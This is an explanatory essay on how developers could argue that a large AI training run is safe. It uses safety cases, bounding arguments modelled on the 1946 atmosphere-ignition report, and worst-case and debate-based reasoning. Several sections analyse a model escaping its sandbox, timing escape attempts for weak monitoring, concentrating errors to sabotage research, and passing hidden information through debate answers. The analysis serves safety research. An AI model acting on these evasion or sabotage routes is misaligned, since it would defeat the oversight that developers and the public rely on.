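# Arguments that a large AI training run is safe despite incomplete theoretical understanding

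## What has to be shown before a large training run begins?

A large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training run is the continuous process in which an algorithm, rather than an engineer, sets those numbers. No theory predicts in detail what the finished model will be able to do or will tend to do. A company that wants a more capable model than any it has built must decide whether to start the run before the model it is worried about exists. Engineers usually argue that a dangerous machine is safe by explaining how it works, but large parts of that explanation are missing for AI models.

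### What happens during a run

Most models are first trained to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Developers feed the network enormous amounts of text split into tokens, each a word or part of one. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review written by more than 100 independent experts, says this process uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. During pretraining, the network only outputs probabilities, which the training software compares with the text, so it has no means of sending an email or running a program.

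Reinforcement learning differs in this respect. The developer gives the model tasks, scores its attempts, and adjusts the weights so that successful sequences of actions become more likely. Some scores come from human judgement and some from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. To repair software or research a question, the model needs tools such as a command line, files or a browser. During either kind of run, the developer periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model, which it can test much like a finished model.

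### Harm before release

A model can cause harm before the public can use it, as METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Thieves can steal the weights, employees can misuse the model, and the model itself can pursue unintended goals, possibly during training.

The last of these is a real concern because models can use tools during training. Developers normally confine a model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what its code can reach. *The Missing Half* (2026), a study of risks that arise during training, points out that developers may deliberately loosen the restrictions when tasks require tools, and that several open-source programs for training models on code have no sandbox at all. The study also says that the risks it describes usually need special conditions and may not appear in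 every setup, but they do appear in some. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a model in training at OpenAI reached the live internet in September 2026 through a network misconfiguration.

Companies also run their most advanced models in-house for weeks or months before any release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

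### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who calls a new model "safe" may mean that the training run will do no serious harm while it lasts, that the company can keep the resulting model and let its staff use it, or that the company can release it to outsiders. One of these claims can easily be true when another is false. For example, a run on a well-isolated cluster could be harmless and still produce a model that no one should release. A model could also do damage during training and later pass every test for release.

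OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) similarly separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that legal obligations still apply mainly when a company releases a system, although California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also address internal use.

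Before starting a large training run, a developer has to show that the run itself is safe, but that is not enough. METR notes that training is harder to reverse than use, because a company can end the risk from use by withdrawing a model from its customers or staff, but once the weights exist, somebody can steal them even if no further training happens. The developer therefore also needs to show that it can store the weights safely and, if staff will work with checkpoints before the run ends, that this internal use is safe. A company trains a model in order to use it, so if it has shown only that the run is harmless, it may end up with a very expensive model, no safe way to use it, and a strong incentive to persuade itself that it has found one.

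### What theory supplies

Theory is of real help with one quantity, a model's average prediction error. Researchers can forecast it before training from the amount of computing and data they will use, with formulas known as scaling laws. They often express this error as perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, equal to that of a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

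A model's average error reveals little about any particular skill. Suppose a dangerous skill matters for one token in a million, and learning it makes the right token about 150 times as probable in those cases. The error on those tokens falls by 5, measured in natural logarithms, but the average over all tokens falls by only 0.000005. Even a good forecast of the average, accurate to 0.01, would have an uncertainty two thousand times as large as that change.

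Perplexity misses more than rare skills. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has proposed perplexity, along with other tests, as a basis for limits on capability, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

There is no comparable theory for anything beyond the average error. Nobody can derive from a network's architecture and training data which specific abilities it will have, what goals it will act on, or how it will behave in a situation unlike those in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. Testing a checkpoint fills some of the gap, but performance in tests before release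 does not reliably predict risk in the real world, and models now distinguish tests from actual use more often than they used to.

### Safety arguments and safety cases

A safety argument is a chain of claims, evidence and assumptions that concludes that some activity is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm. A safety case is a safety argument written down in full, with its evidence, for a specific activity and setting, so that others can review it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components: objectives that define what counts as safe enough, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope within which all of this is valid. The paper's example of an objective is a chance below one in ten million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe until someone argues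 convincingly that it is safe. Good test results alone are not a safety case, because someone still has to explain why they are enough.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Makers in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally shown that a design was safe by showing that it followed the relevant rules. Buhl and colleagues recount that, after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules did not encourage anyone to think comprehensively about what could go wrong, and safety cases developed as the alternative. They later spread to aerospace, defence, software and self-driving cars.

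Feakins and colleagues also draw on aviation for their main criticism of how AI researchers have borrowed the idea of a safety case. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduce the chance of harm. They also test it, for example against bird strikes, but the tests are one step among many. Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for AI tend to begin when the model is finished and rest on the developer's failure to find anything wrong with it. The criticism seems fair, and it matters for training runs because the decision to start one comes long before there is a finished model to examine. Buhl and colleagues name the start of a run as a decision that a safety case could inform, but their main example is deployment.

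Developers have no ready template for an AI safety case as rigorous as those used in the nuclear industry. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues acknowledge in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written for the UK's AI Security Institute, that full and correct safety cases for the most advanced AI systems are not yet possible. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" in its guidelines for reinforcement learning, quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

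### Four kinds of argument, and when each is available

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a safety case could use into four kinds, using the example of a robber and a diamond.

- **Inability:** the model lacks the capability to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. The robber is an infant.
- **Control:** the model could not cause a catastrophe given the restrictions around it, such as isolation and monitoring. The robber is in jail.
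- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause a catastrophe but consistently behaves in ways that avoid it. The robber does not steal.
- **Deference:** a credible AI adviser judges that the model is safe. The head of the security firm vouches for the diamond.

Clymer and colleagues wrote their framework for deployment decisions, though they note that it could be adapted to decisions about continuing a training run. Their four kinds of safety argument differ greatly in how well they can be supported before a run starts.

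Inability arguments normally depend on testing. A red team (people who play the attacker) lists ways to cause a catastrophe and designs harmless stand-in tasks that any such attempt would require. The developer then trains the model further on demonstrations of those tasks, to draw out its best performance, and checks that it still fails. These tests need a trained model, so before a run the developer can only forecast what the model will be unable to do. If the run starts from scratch, the inability argument is sound at first, because a network with random weights can do nothing, but it weakens as training proceeds. Tests at each checkpoint can renew it, provided that no dangerous ability appears and does harm between checkpoints. A reinforcement-learning run that starts from an already capable model can't rely on this initial inability.

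Control arguments are the safety arguments that a developer can prepare most fully in advance. The developer can build the sandbox and monitors before the run, and red teams can use older models to help attack them. But the red teams must attack about as well as the new model could, so the argument still depends on a forecast of that model's capabilities. It also assumes that the weights are secure, because a thief could run a stolen model without restrictions.

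A trustworthiness argument needs observations of the model's behaviour across a wide range of circumstances, and these can only come from a checkpoint. Until one exists, developers have to reason from earlier models and smaller runs. OpenAI did this in August 2026, when it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs and evaluations (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026).

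In principle, a developer could make a deference argument by having an existing model review the plans for its successor. But the developer would first have to argue that the reviewing model is trustworthy, and even an honest model could only forecast how the training run would turn out. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues judged that the models of that time were far from credible enough for this role.

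Clymer et al. (2024) expected developers to argue first that their models are unable to cause a catastrophe and then, as models grew more powerful, to rely on control measures, then on the models' trustworthiness, and finally on deference to AI advisors. Fewer of these arguments are available before a training run. When a forecast of the model's capabilities can no longer support an inability argument, the safety case rests mostly on control.

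### Taking a claim apart

"This run will not cause a catastrophe" is too vague to test. Clymer and colleagues recommend replacing it with concrete claims, such as that all weights will stay on the developer's servers, and then breaking those into narrower claims. Suppose a developer plans a three-month reinforcement-learning run in which a model writes and executes code, and will accept a total chance of catastrophe of 0.1%. (Clymer and colleagues give that threshold as an example. Every other number here is invented.) The developer identifies three ways the run could cause a catastrophe.

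| Route | What would have to happen | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | The model becomes able to break out of the sandbox (0.2), tries to do so (0.05), and succeeds before the monitors catch it (0.02) | 0.0002 |
| Theft | Outsiders steal a checkpoint (0.003) and cause a catastrophe with it (0.1) | 0.0003 |
| Misuse | An employee causes a catastrophe with a checkpoint | 0.0001 |

The chance that at least one of these happens is no greater than their sum, 0.0006, so the plan passes. (The table counts every successful escape as a catastrophe, which is pessimistic.)

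The figure of 0.02 covers the whole run, however many attempts the model makes, only if the developer stops everything at the first attempt it catches. If 2 attempts in 100 succeed and the monitors catch the other 98, the chance that an attempt succeeds before one is caught is 2/(2 + 98), or 0.02. Clymer and colleagues give this formula but warn that real attempts are not independent, since a model that fails unnoticed may learn something about the defences.

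Reviewers should examine the multiplication in the escape row most closely. It is valid only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The 0.02 is wrong if it comes from trials with an older, weaker model, because a model good enough to break out of the sandbox is probably also better at avoiding the monitors. Replacing it with 0.5 raises the risk from the escape route alone to 0.005, five times the limit for the entire run. The table also has no row for a route that nobody thought of. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes the general point that safety cases are less useful when risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model.

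The table puts the chance that the model tries to escape at 0.05. This is a claim about the model's trustworthiness, and before the run there is no checkpoint to support it, so a cautious developer would set it to 1. If the other numbers in the table stay the same, the risk from the escape route is then 0.004 and the plan fails. The developer could get back under the limit without any evidence about the model's intentions by improving the monitoring until only 1 escape attempt in 500 succeeds, instead of the original 1 in 50. The total risk would then be 0.0008, and a red team could start checking the 1-in-500 figure before the run begins.

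## How did physicists show that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere?

Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, had no measurement of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed a rate that was almost certainly too high. The cautious developer in the last example treated the chance of an escape attempt in much the same way. The physicists' reasoning is a bounding argument, which shows that a quantity cannot exceed some limit but does not calculate its actual value.

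### Teller's question

In July 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss nuclear weapons. Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski were among them, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Teller hoped to use the heat of a fission bomb to start fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in a tank of deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen).

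Bethe told Horgan in a 1991 interview (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*) that Teller then came into the office and asked what the same heat would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If that energy made the neighbouring nitrogen fuse too, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

Bethe found the reaction extremely unlikely. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to Arthur Compton, head of the project's Chicago laboratory and an authority on radiation. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men thought they needed further experiments to rule out a runaway reaction. According to *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* (Wiescher), experimenters at the University of Notre Dame studied how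 electrons and radiation would carry energy out of a fireball, and their results agreed with Compton's estimates. But nobody measured nitrogen fusion before the first bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945.

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote out the argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602), a secret Los Alamos report dated August 1946, a year after Trinity. Bethe insisted that earlier calculations had already settled the matter, but LA-602 gives the reasoning in detail.

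### What a spreading reaction would need

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller started from a condition that any spreading reaction has to meet, rather than trying to simulate an explosion. Each newly heated region of air must gain energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. If losses exceed gains at every temperature, the air cannot ignite.

At the temperatures in question, atoms separate into bare nuclei and free electrons. Fusion releases fast particles, which collide with nuclei and heat them. The nuclei pass some of this heat on to the electrons. When an electron swerves past a nucleus, it emits X-rays known as bremsstrahlung ("braking radiation"). Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they escape, and this is the main way the hot region loses energy.

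If X-rays escape from the fireball, fusion has to release energy faster than they carry it away. The physicists concluded that even a fireball large enough to trap its X-rays would not stay hot enough to sustain fusion. Space filled with radiation has an enormous heat capacity, so fusion would supply far too little energy to keep it at the required temperature. By a rough calculation, fusing all the nitrogen in a cubic metre of air releases about 6 × 10¹³ joules. If all of that energy stayed in place as radiation, the temperature would be about 17 million kelvin, and nitrogen nuclei hardly ever fuse at that temperature.

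### Choosing the most dangerous reaction

The authors next had to decide which nuclear reactions to count. They wrote that, because knowledge of these reactions was uncertain, they would exaggerate the danger at every questionable point.

The physicists analyzed the fusion of nitrogen with nitrogen because the other common nuclei in air, such as oxygen, are much more stable and yield comparatively little energy. Two nitrogen nuclei can combine in several ways. Merging completely into silicon releases the most energy, but this happens rarely, and much of the energy leaves as gamma rays, which cannot keep the reaction going. They therefore based their calculation on the reaction that produces a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), with 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy to heat the air. They assumed that every fusion released this amount, although some release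 less.

They also considered the reactions they were leaving out. An explosion over the ocean would raise clouds of steam, adding hydrogen to the air, but one of the two energetic reactions between hydrogen and nitrogen needs a scarce form of nitrogen, and hydrogen nuclei are also smaller targets. The particles released by fusion might react with fresh nitrogen, but measurements, at least at lower energies, showed that such reactions were much less likely than the physicists had assumed nitrogen-nitrogen reactions to be.

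That assumed rate was the boldest exaggeration. Physicists express the likelihood of a reaction as a cross section, the area of the target that a particle would have to hit. For two nitrogen nuclei, the authors used 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), roughly the area within which the nuclei touch. In effect, they assumed that nuclei fuse whenever they touch. They did one calculation with this assumption at all energies, and another in which slow nuclei fuse only as often as quantum tunnelling through their electrical repulsion allows.

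### Comparing gain with loss

The rate at which a nitrogen nucleus gains energy is then a short multiplication:

gain = ½ × N × σ × v × Q

N is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre (4 × 10¹⁹), σ is the cross section, v is the average speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and Q is the energy per fusion. The factor of ½ appears because each reaction involves two nuclei.

Temperatures in this calculation are also in MeV, and 1 MeV corresponds to about 11.6 billion kelvin. At 10 MeV the nuclei approach each other at about 1.9 × 10⁹ centimetres per second, so on these assumptions a nucleus would last about 7 millionths of a second before fusing, which corresponds to a rate of about 150,000 fusions per second. Multiplying this rate by half of 17.7 MeV gives a gain of about 1.3 million MeV per second.

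The energy lost to radiation is harder to calculate because the electrons are cooler than the nuclei, and cooler electrons radiate less. Assuming a single temperature would have overstated the loss and made the air look safer than it was. So for each temperature of the nuclei, the physicists found the electron temperature at which electrons radiate energy as fast as they receive it.

They called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. According to *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (Yiu, 2020), the gain is only a thousandth of the loss at about 11 billion kelvin. The ratio falls quickly as the air gets hotter, because more nuclei have enough energy to overcome their repulsion. Once nearly every collision counts as a fusion, extra heat can only make collisions more frequent, so the gain rises much more slowly. The ratio is smallest, about 1.6, at a temperature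 just above 10 MeV.

The loss is still larger than the gain, but not by much, and the authors called the falling ratio disquieting. The gain is proportional to the cross section, so it would have exceeded the loss at 10 MeV if the true cross section were above 3.2 barns instead of 2. Wiescher calls the 2-barn figure a crude estimate that most likely gave a reliable upper limit. The authors wanted a better measurement, even though they thought air could hardly reach such temperatures. According to Yiu, bombs briefly reach tens of millions of degrees, which is less than a thousandth of 10 MeV.

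### Further protection

The figure of 1.6 leaves out inverse Compton scattering, an energy loss that grows with the size of the fireball. In a large volume of hot air, an X-ray is likely to hit an electron before it escapes, and on average it takes energy from the electron, which moves still more energy into radiation. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" estimated that this loss would begin to quench the reaction while the burning region was still small compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

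They then asked whether a bomb could heat enough air. If the hot region is too small, the particles from fusion escape before giving up their energy. They took a radius of 57 metres as the minimum for alpha particles. A sphere of air that size contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, each nucleus carries 15 MeV on average, so heating the nuclei alone takes 6 × 10³² MeV.

One kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV if all of it fissions. More than a million kilograms would therefore have to fission completely and put all their energy into the air. The Trinity bomb released about as much energy as one kilogram. The physicists also estimated that at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy could go into heating the air in this way, which raises the requirement to more than 100 million kilograms.

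They worried more about a hydrogen bomb, which Teller already had in mind, because burning deuterium loses less of its energy as radiation. But they concluded that the bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres to ignite the atmosphere. The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Union's 50-megaton Tsar Bomba of 1961, released less than 1/400 of the energy needed to heat the nuclei in that 57-metre sphere.

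### Why missing measurements did not ruin the argument

Physicists based much of their argument on conservation of energy. Any spreading reaction needs energy to heat fresh air, and they knew how much energy nitrogen could release. They could therefore calculate a limit on the outcome without predicting the fireball's shape or movement.

Air also contains few kinds of nuclei, which can react in a limited number of ways, so the authors could give a reason for including or dismissing each reaction. Where they lacked a measurement, they could safely overestimate the cross section. A larger cross section means more gain, so an overestimate could only make the air look easier to ignite than it is.

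The argument also had two parts that could fail separately. An error in the cross section would threaten the ratio of 1.6 without changing the energy needed to heat the air, which depended on the 57-metre radius. Ignition would require both parts to be wrong, and the energy requirement had a far larger margin of safety.

Later experiments supported the main assumption of the 1946 calculation. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure fusion between nuclei such as nitrogen and oxygen. Alexander Zucker, one of the experimenters, recalled that nobody told them directly why anyone wanted the data. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen fused less readily than the calculation had assumed.

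### What the authors and Bridgman doubted

According to a 1959 magazine article, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had exceeded about three in a million. Yiu recounts that when a radiation physicist repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were more guarded. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, and that unlimited spread was even less likely. But they allowed for a distant possibility that some less simple kind of burning could sustain itself. They also considered further work highly desirable, because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

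The physicists also warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through its shock and radioactive contamination. They had calculated only whether the reaction would spread without limit.

Percy Bridgman had made a broader objection in March 1946, five months before the date of the report. Bridgman, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on high pressures, worried that the underwater test planned for that summer might ignite the ocean. He admitted in a letter to Bethe that he knew little nuclear physics, but he doubted that even the best minds had enough imagination to foresee what might happen in such unfamiliar conditions. He found the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe "exceedingly weak".

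A physicist can exaggerate the danger of every reaction on a list and still miss one that isn't on it. Wiescher and Langanke point out that LA-602 left out the reaction in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. That reaction uses up a neutron and releases little energy, so it could not have set the air on fire. But by the 1960s, nuclear tests had roughly doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the Earth's atmosphere.

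Conservation of energy partly answers Bridgman, because it also limits reactions that nobody has thought of. It cannot rule out every unfamiliar way of burning, and the authors did not claim that it did. Experience with weapons also gave physicists good reason to doubt that air would burn by accident. Bethe told Horgan that in 1942 the group had expected liquid deuterium to ignite easily, but it proved very difficult to ignite with an atomic bomb, and nitrogen is far harder to fuse than deuterium.

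In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, also calculated that an ocean with twenty times as much deuterium as Earth's could ignite, given a bomb of 20 million megatons. Presenting a bound this way is useful because a reviewer can see which facts would have to be wrong, and by how much, for the conclusion to fail.

Bridgman also feared that the public would turn against science if it later learned that physicists had accepted such a risk on flimsy grounds. Before the underwater test, the admiral in command simply assured the public that the bomb would not start a chain reaction in the water. Bethe published a short article on the question, but LA-602, which contained the detailed calculation and the doubts, stayed secret until 1979.

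### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it produced about 15. Heavy fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

The fuel contained two forms of lithium. Lithium-6 absorbs a neutron and produces tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen, which fuses readily with deuterium. The designers counted on this reaction but treated the more abundant lithium-7 as nearly inert. Very fast neutrons can break lithium-7 apart, which also produces tritium and leaves a neutron free to cause further reactions. The extra tritium increased fusion, and the extra neutrons caused more fission in the bomb's uranium casing.

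Bravo's designers had made a best estimate of the yield, not an upper bound, so the test does not refute bounding arguments in general. But a bound that left out the same reaction could have failed for the same reason. The two calculations differ in how they treated a reaction that nobody had measured properly. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused every time they touched, whereas Bravo's designers in effect set the contribution of lithium-7 close to zero. If they had assumed that every fast neutron striking lithium-7 produced tritium, they would have described the physics less accurately but had a much safer upper limit on the yield.

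The 1946 margin between energy loss and gain was too small to cover an error as large as Bravo's. If the calculation had understated the energy gain by the same factor of 2.5, the ratio of loss to gain would have dropped from 1.6 to 0.64, and gains would have exceeded losses. The argument would then have depended on the impossibility of heating enough air. That shortfall was so large that a factor of 2.5 would have made no difference.

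### Conditions for a sound bounding argument

Suppose an AI developer claims that a model's weights cannot leave its servers over the network during a 90-day training run. The weights take up 2,000 gigabytes, and a hardware device limits outgoing traffic to 2 gigabytes a day, so at most 180 gigabytes, about one-eleventh of the total, can leave. (The numbers are invented.) This is a bounding argument, and a reviewer can check it against the conditions that the nuclear cases suggest.

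1. The harm must require a minimum amount of something that people can measure and limit. For the atmosphere this was energy, and here it is the number of bytes.
2. The argument must cover every route to the harm, or give a reason that also applies to routes nobody has listed. The traffic limit does nothing about an employee with a portable drive or a second connection that everyone has forgotten.
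3. Each unknown must take its most dangerous plausible value, which is possible only if the developer knows which direction is dangerous. If nobody has tested how far the weights can be compressed, the developer should assume strong compression, not none.
4. The margin must be larger than the errors that could remain. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would shrink the margin from a factor of 11 to less than 3.
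5. The limit must hold in all the conditions that the activity could create. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller checked every temperature, not just those they expected. A model that learns to write software might also learn to change the settings of the device that limits its traffic, which is a problem that nitrogen never posed.
6. The limit must apply to the harm itself and not only to its most extreme form. A model could attack an outside computer by sending far less than 180 gigabytes, just as a nuclear reaction could have caused a catastrophe without burning the whole atmosphere.
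7. People who did not write the argument must be able to check it, and experiments should test the assumptions that carry the most weight. In this case, a red team could try to send more than 2 gigabytes in a day before the run begins.

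## Can worst-case assumptions replace a theory of the model?

In a worst-case argument, a developer argues that harm stays acceptable even if every uncertain factor takes its most dangerous value within a stated range. The cautious developer in the three-month example made a small argument of this kind by setting the chance of an escape attempt to 1. A developer who assumes the model will do the most harmful thing it can does not need a theory of its goals.

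### Everything depends on the set

The claim has this form:

for every behaviour b in S, H(b) < h

A behaviour b is everything the model outputs during the run, H(b) is the harm it would cause, and h is the most harm the developer will accept. The claim does not mention the model's goals, so it covers helpful and malicious models equally, as long as their behaviour is in S.

If S contains every sequence of characters that the model could physically output, the claim is almost certainly false. Some of those sequences are working attacks on the sandbox, and others would persuade an engineer to copy the weights onto a laptop. Even a network with random weights has a tiny chance of producing one. If S contains only the behaviours that the developer saw in tests, the claim may be true, but it doesn't cover the behaviours that people were worried about, and the model may do something new months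 into the run.

A useful S lies in between, and its limits have to hold whatever the model is trying to do. Sometimes the set is small enough to check directly. If only one yes-or-no answer leaves the sandbox, and the staff have decided beforehand how they will respond to each, a reviewer can examine both cases. But a report of 2,000 characters in an alphabet of 64 symbols can take 64²⁰⁰⁰ forms, or about 10³⁶¹². The developer must then either give an argument that covers all of them or exclude the dangerous ones by claiming that the model could not find them. That claim is about the model's capabilities, so the safety argument again depends on part of the missing theory.

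### Looking for something like energy

In the 1946 argument, energy limited every possible reaction. Computing power could serve the same purpose only if we knew the minimum number of operations a catastrophe requires. A sealed building full of chips can do only so many operations a day, but nobody knows that minimum, and a clever method needs fewer operations than a clumsy one. A limit on time has the same weakness, and parallel copies can also fit more work into the same period. A thousand copies working for 12 hours have 500 days of working time in total.

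Limiting access is a better candidate. A model with no network connection cannot attack an outside computer over the network, however capable it is. But engineers can get this limit wrong, as OpenAI did when a misconfigured network let a model in training reach the internet. A model that breaks one limit may also be able to relax the others. Once it is outside the sandbox, it can steal computing power and run for longer.

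Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, use a different quantity, the number of harmful actions. They consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it. If sabotaging the research takes at least Z harmful actions, and the agent cannot take that many before the developer resets it, the sabotage fails. This is closer to a bounding argument, but someone still has to decide what counts as one action and estimate Z.

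### Missing routes and misleading pessimism

The argument must also cover every route to harm. Buhl and colleagues derive their list by asking how the agent can affect the world. It works in an offline datacentre, so it can act only by escaping or through what the developers take out of the building. They might take out a legitimate product, such as a research paper, or something illegitimate, such as malicious code. The routes are therefore false research, malicious code and escape. This method is safer than collecting everyone's worries, because it can miss a route only by overlooking a way out of the building.

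An exit can still carry more than one kind of harm. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a mathematical model of two AI systems arguing before a judge. A debater defending a correct answer can usually choose among many acceptable statements, and it can use that choice to convey information about something else. The amount conveyed in each round can be tiny, yet the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds without changing who wins. A developer who listed only "the judge reaches a wrong answer" as a harm would miss this.

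The pessimistic assumption is also harder to identify. Assuming that a model attacks at every opportunity can be optimistic, even though it seems as cautious as the physicists' oversized cross section. In an invented example, the monitors catch every escape attempt in 95% of situations but only 60% of attempts in the other 5%. A model that attacks at its first opportunity succeeds 2% of the time, which is the rate a red team that attacks constantly would report. A model that recognises the weak situations and waits for one succeeds 40% of the time.

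A similar problem arises when a copy of the model monitors the other copies. Greater capability strengthens both the attacker and the monitor, so it isn't clear whether a high or a low estimate of capability is more cautious. The developer can assume a very capable attacker and a useless monitor, which gives a valid bound, though perhaps one that no plan could meet. Otherwise it must calculate the risk at every level of capability and take the highest, as the physicists did with temperature. That requires knowing how attacking and monitoring improve together, which again requires some theory of the model.

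### When single errors are tolerable

A worst-case argument is much easier to make if no single action can do much damage. In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about average performance over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the model. The model may do badly for a while in unfamiliar situations, but further training corrects it before anything irreversible happens.

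Christiano makes this precise with three quantities. The most that one decision can cost, assuming the model behaves well ever after, is ρ. The delay before the model has learned from a decision, counted in decisions, is k. The total number of decisions is T. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a model that always does what its developers want, to the order of

ρ × k × √T

Suppose each decision can lose at most 1 unit and the delay is 100 decisions. Ignoring the constant that "order of" leaves unspecified, the total loss after a million decisions is at most 100,000 units, or 0.1 per decision. After 100 million decisions, it is at most 1 million units, or 0.01 per decision. If one decision can lose 10 million units, the limit for the first million decisions rises to a trillion units, and a good long-run average does not protect a company that a single such loss would ruin.

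This limit has been proved only for convex problems, where the error has no false low points for training to get stuck in. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and Christiano argues only informally that it should behave similarly. He also assumes that the developer can score decisions correctly. He warns that if people cannot understand what the model is doing, things can go badly wrong through many small steps, none of which looks alarming.

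Even though training continuously corrects the model, a training run is low-stakes only while no action during the run can do lasting damage. An agent that can reach a hospital's computers is in a high-stakes setting, even if the next training update would have discouraged it from attacking them.

### A safety case based on debate

Buhl and colleagues combine a worst-case argument with a method for reducing errors. In debate, two models argue about an answer, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning side. The judge should not have to understand the whole problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one model writing a large change to a program while another looks for faults. The models may end up disagreeing about which version of a library the program uses, which a person can look up.

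Buhl and colleagues imagine training a slightly superhuman research agent this way. It works in the offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and returns something like a paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. Training through debate continues while the agent is in use. Their argument has four main claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium, where neither debater could do noticeably better with another strategy.
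2. At such an equilibrium, the model gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a limit, ε, while the model is in use.
4. With that error rate, the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues use worst-case reasoning in the claim about outcomes. They cannot tell which errors the judge will miss, so they assume that every error does as much harm as it could, as if a competent enemy had chosen it. In effect, S contains every way of behaving badly in at most a fraction ε of actions.

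Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent takes 1,000 actions per session, the error rate is 0.1%, and sabotage requires 10 bad actions. The average is one bad action per session. If errors are independent, the chance of 10 or more in a session is about one in ten million. But a model that intends sabotage would concentrate its errors. It could take no bad actions in nine sessions out of ten and 10 in the tenth, with the same average. The chance of sabotage would then be 10% per session, nearly a million times higher.

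Buhl and colleagues propose supporting this step with a calculation of the expected number of bad actions. An average alone guarantees only that the chance of sabotage is at most the expected number divided by Z, which is 1/10 here. Unless the developer can also argue that bad actions don't cluster, it would need an error rate of one in a million to bring that bound down to one in 10,000. Resetting the datacentre makes it harder to spread a plan over several sessions, but does not help with errors within a single session.

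Buhl and colleagues point out that continued training might also make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to cause a disaster. In a high-stakes setting, one is enough. Even if errors are independent, an agent with a 0.1% error rate then has a 63% chance of causing a disaster in a session of 1,000 actions. The developer also can't rely on continued training to correct the model, because the correction comes after the harm. Instead, the developer would need evidence that the model behaves equally well under distribution shift, when the situations it acts in differ from those it was tested in.

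### Where the support is missing

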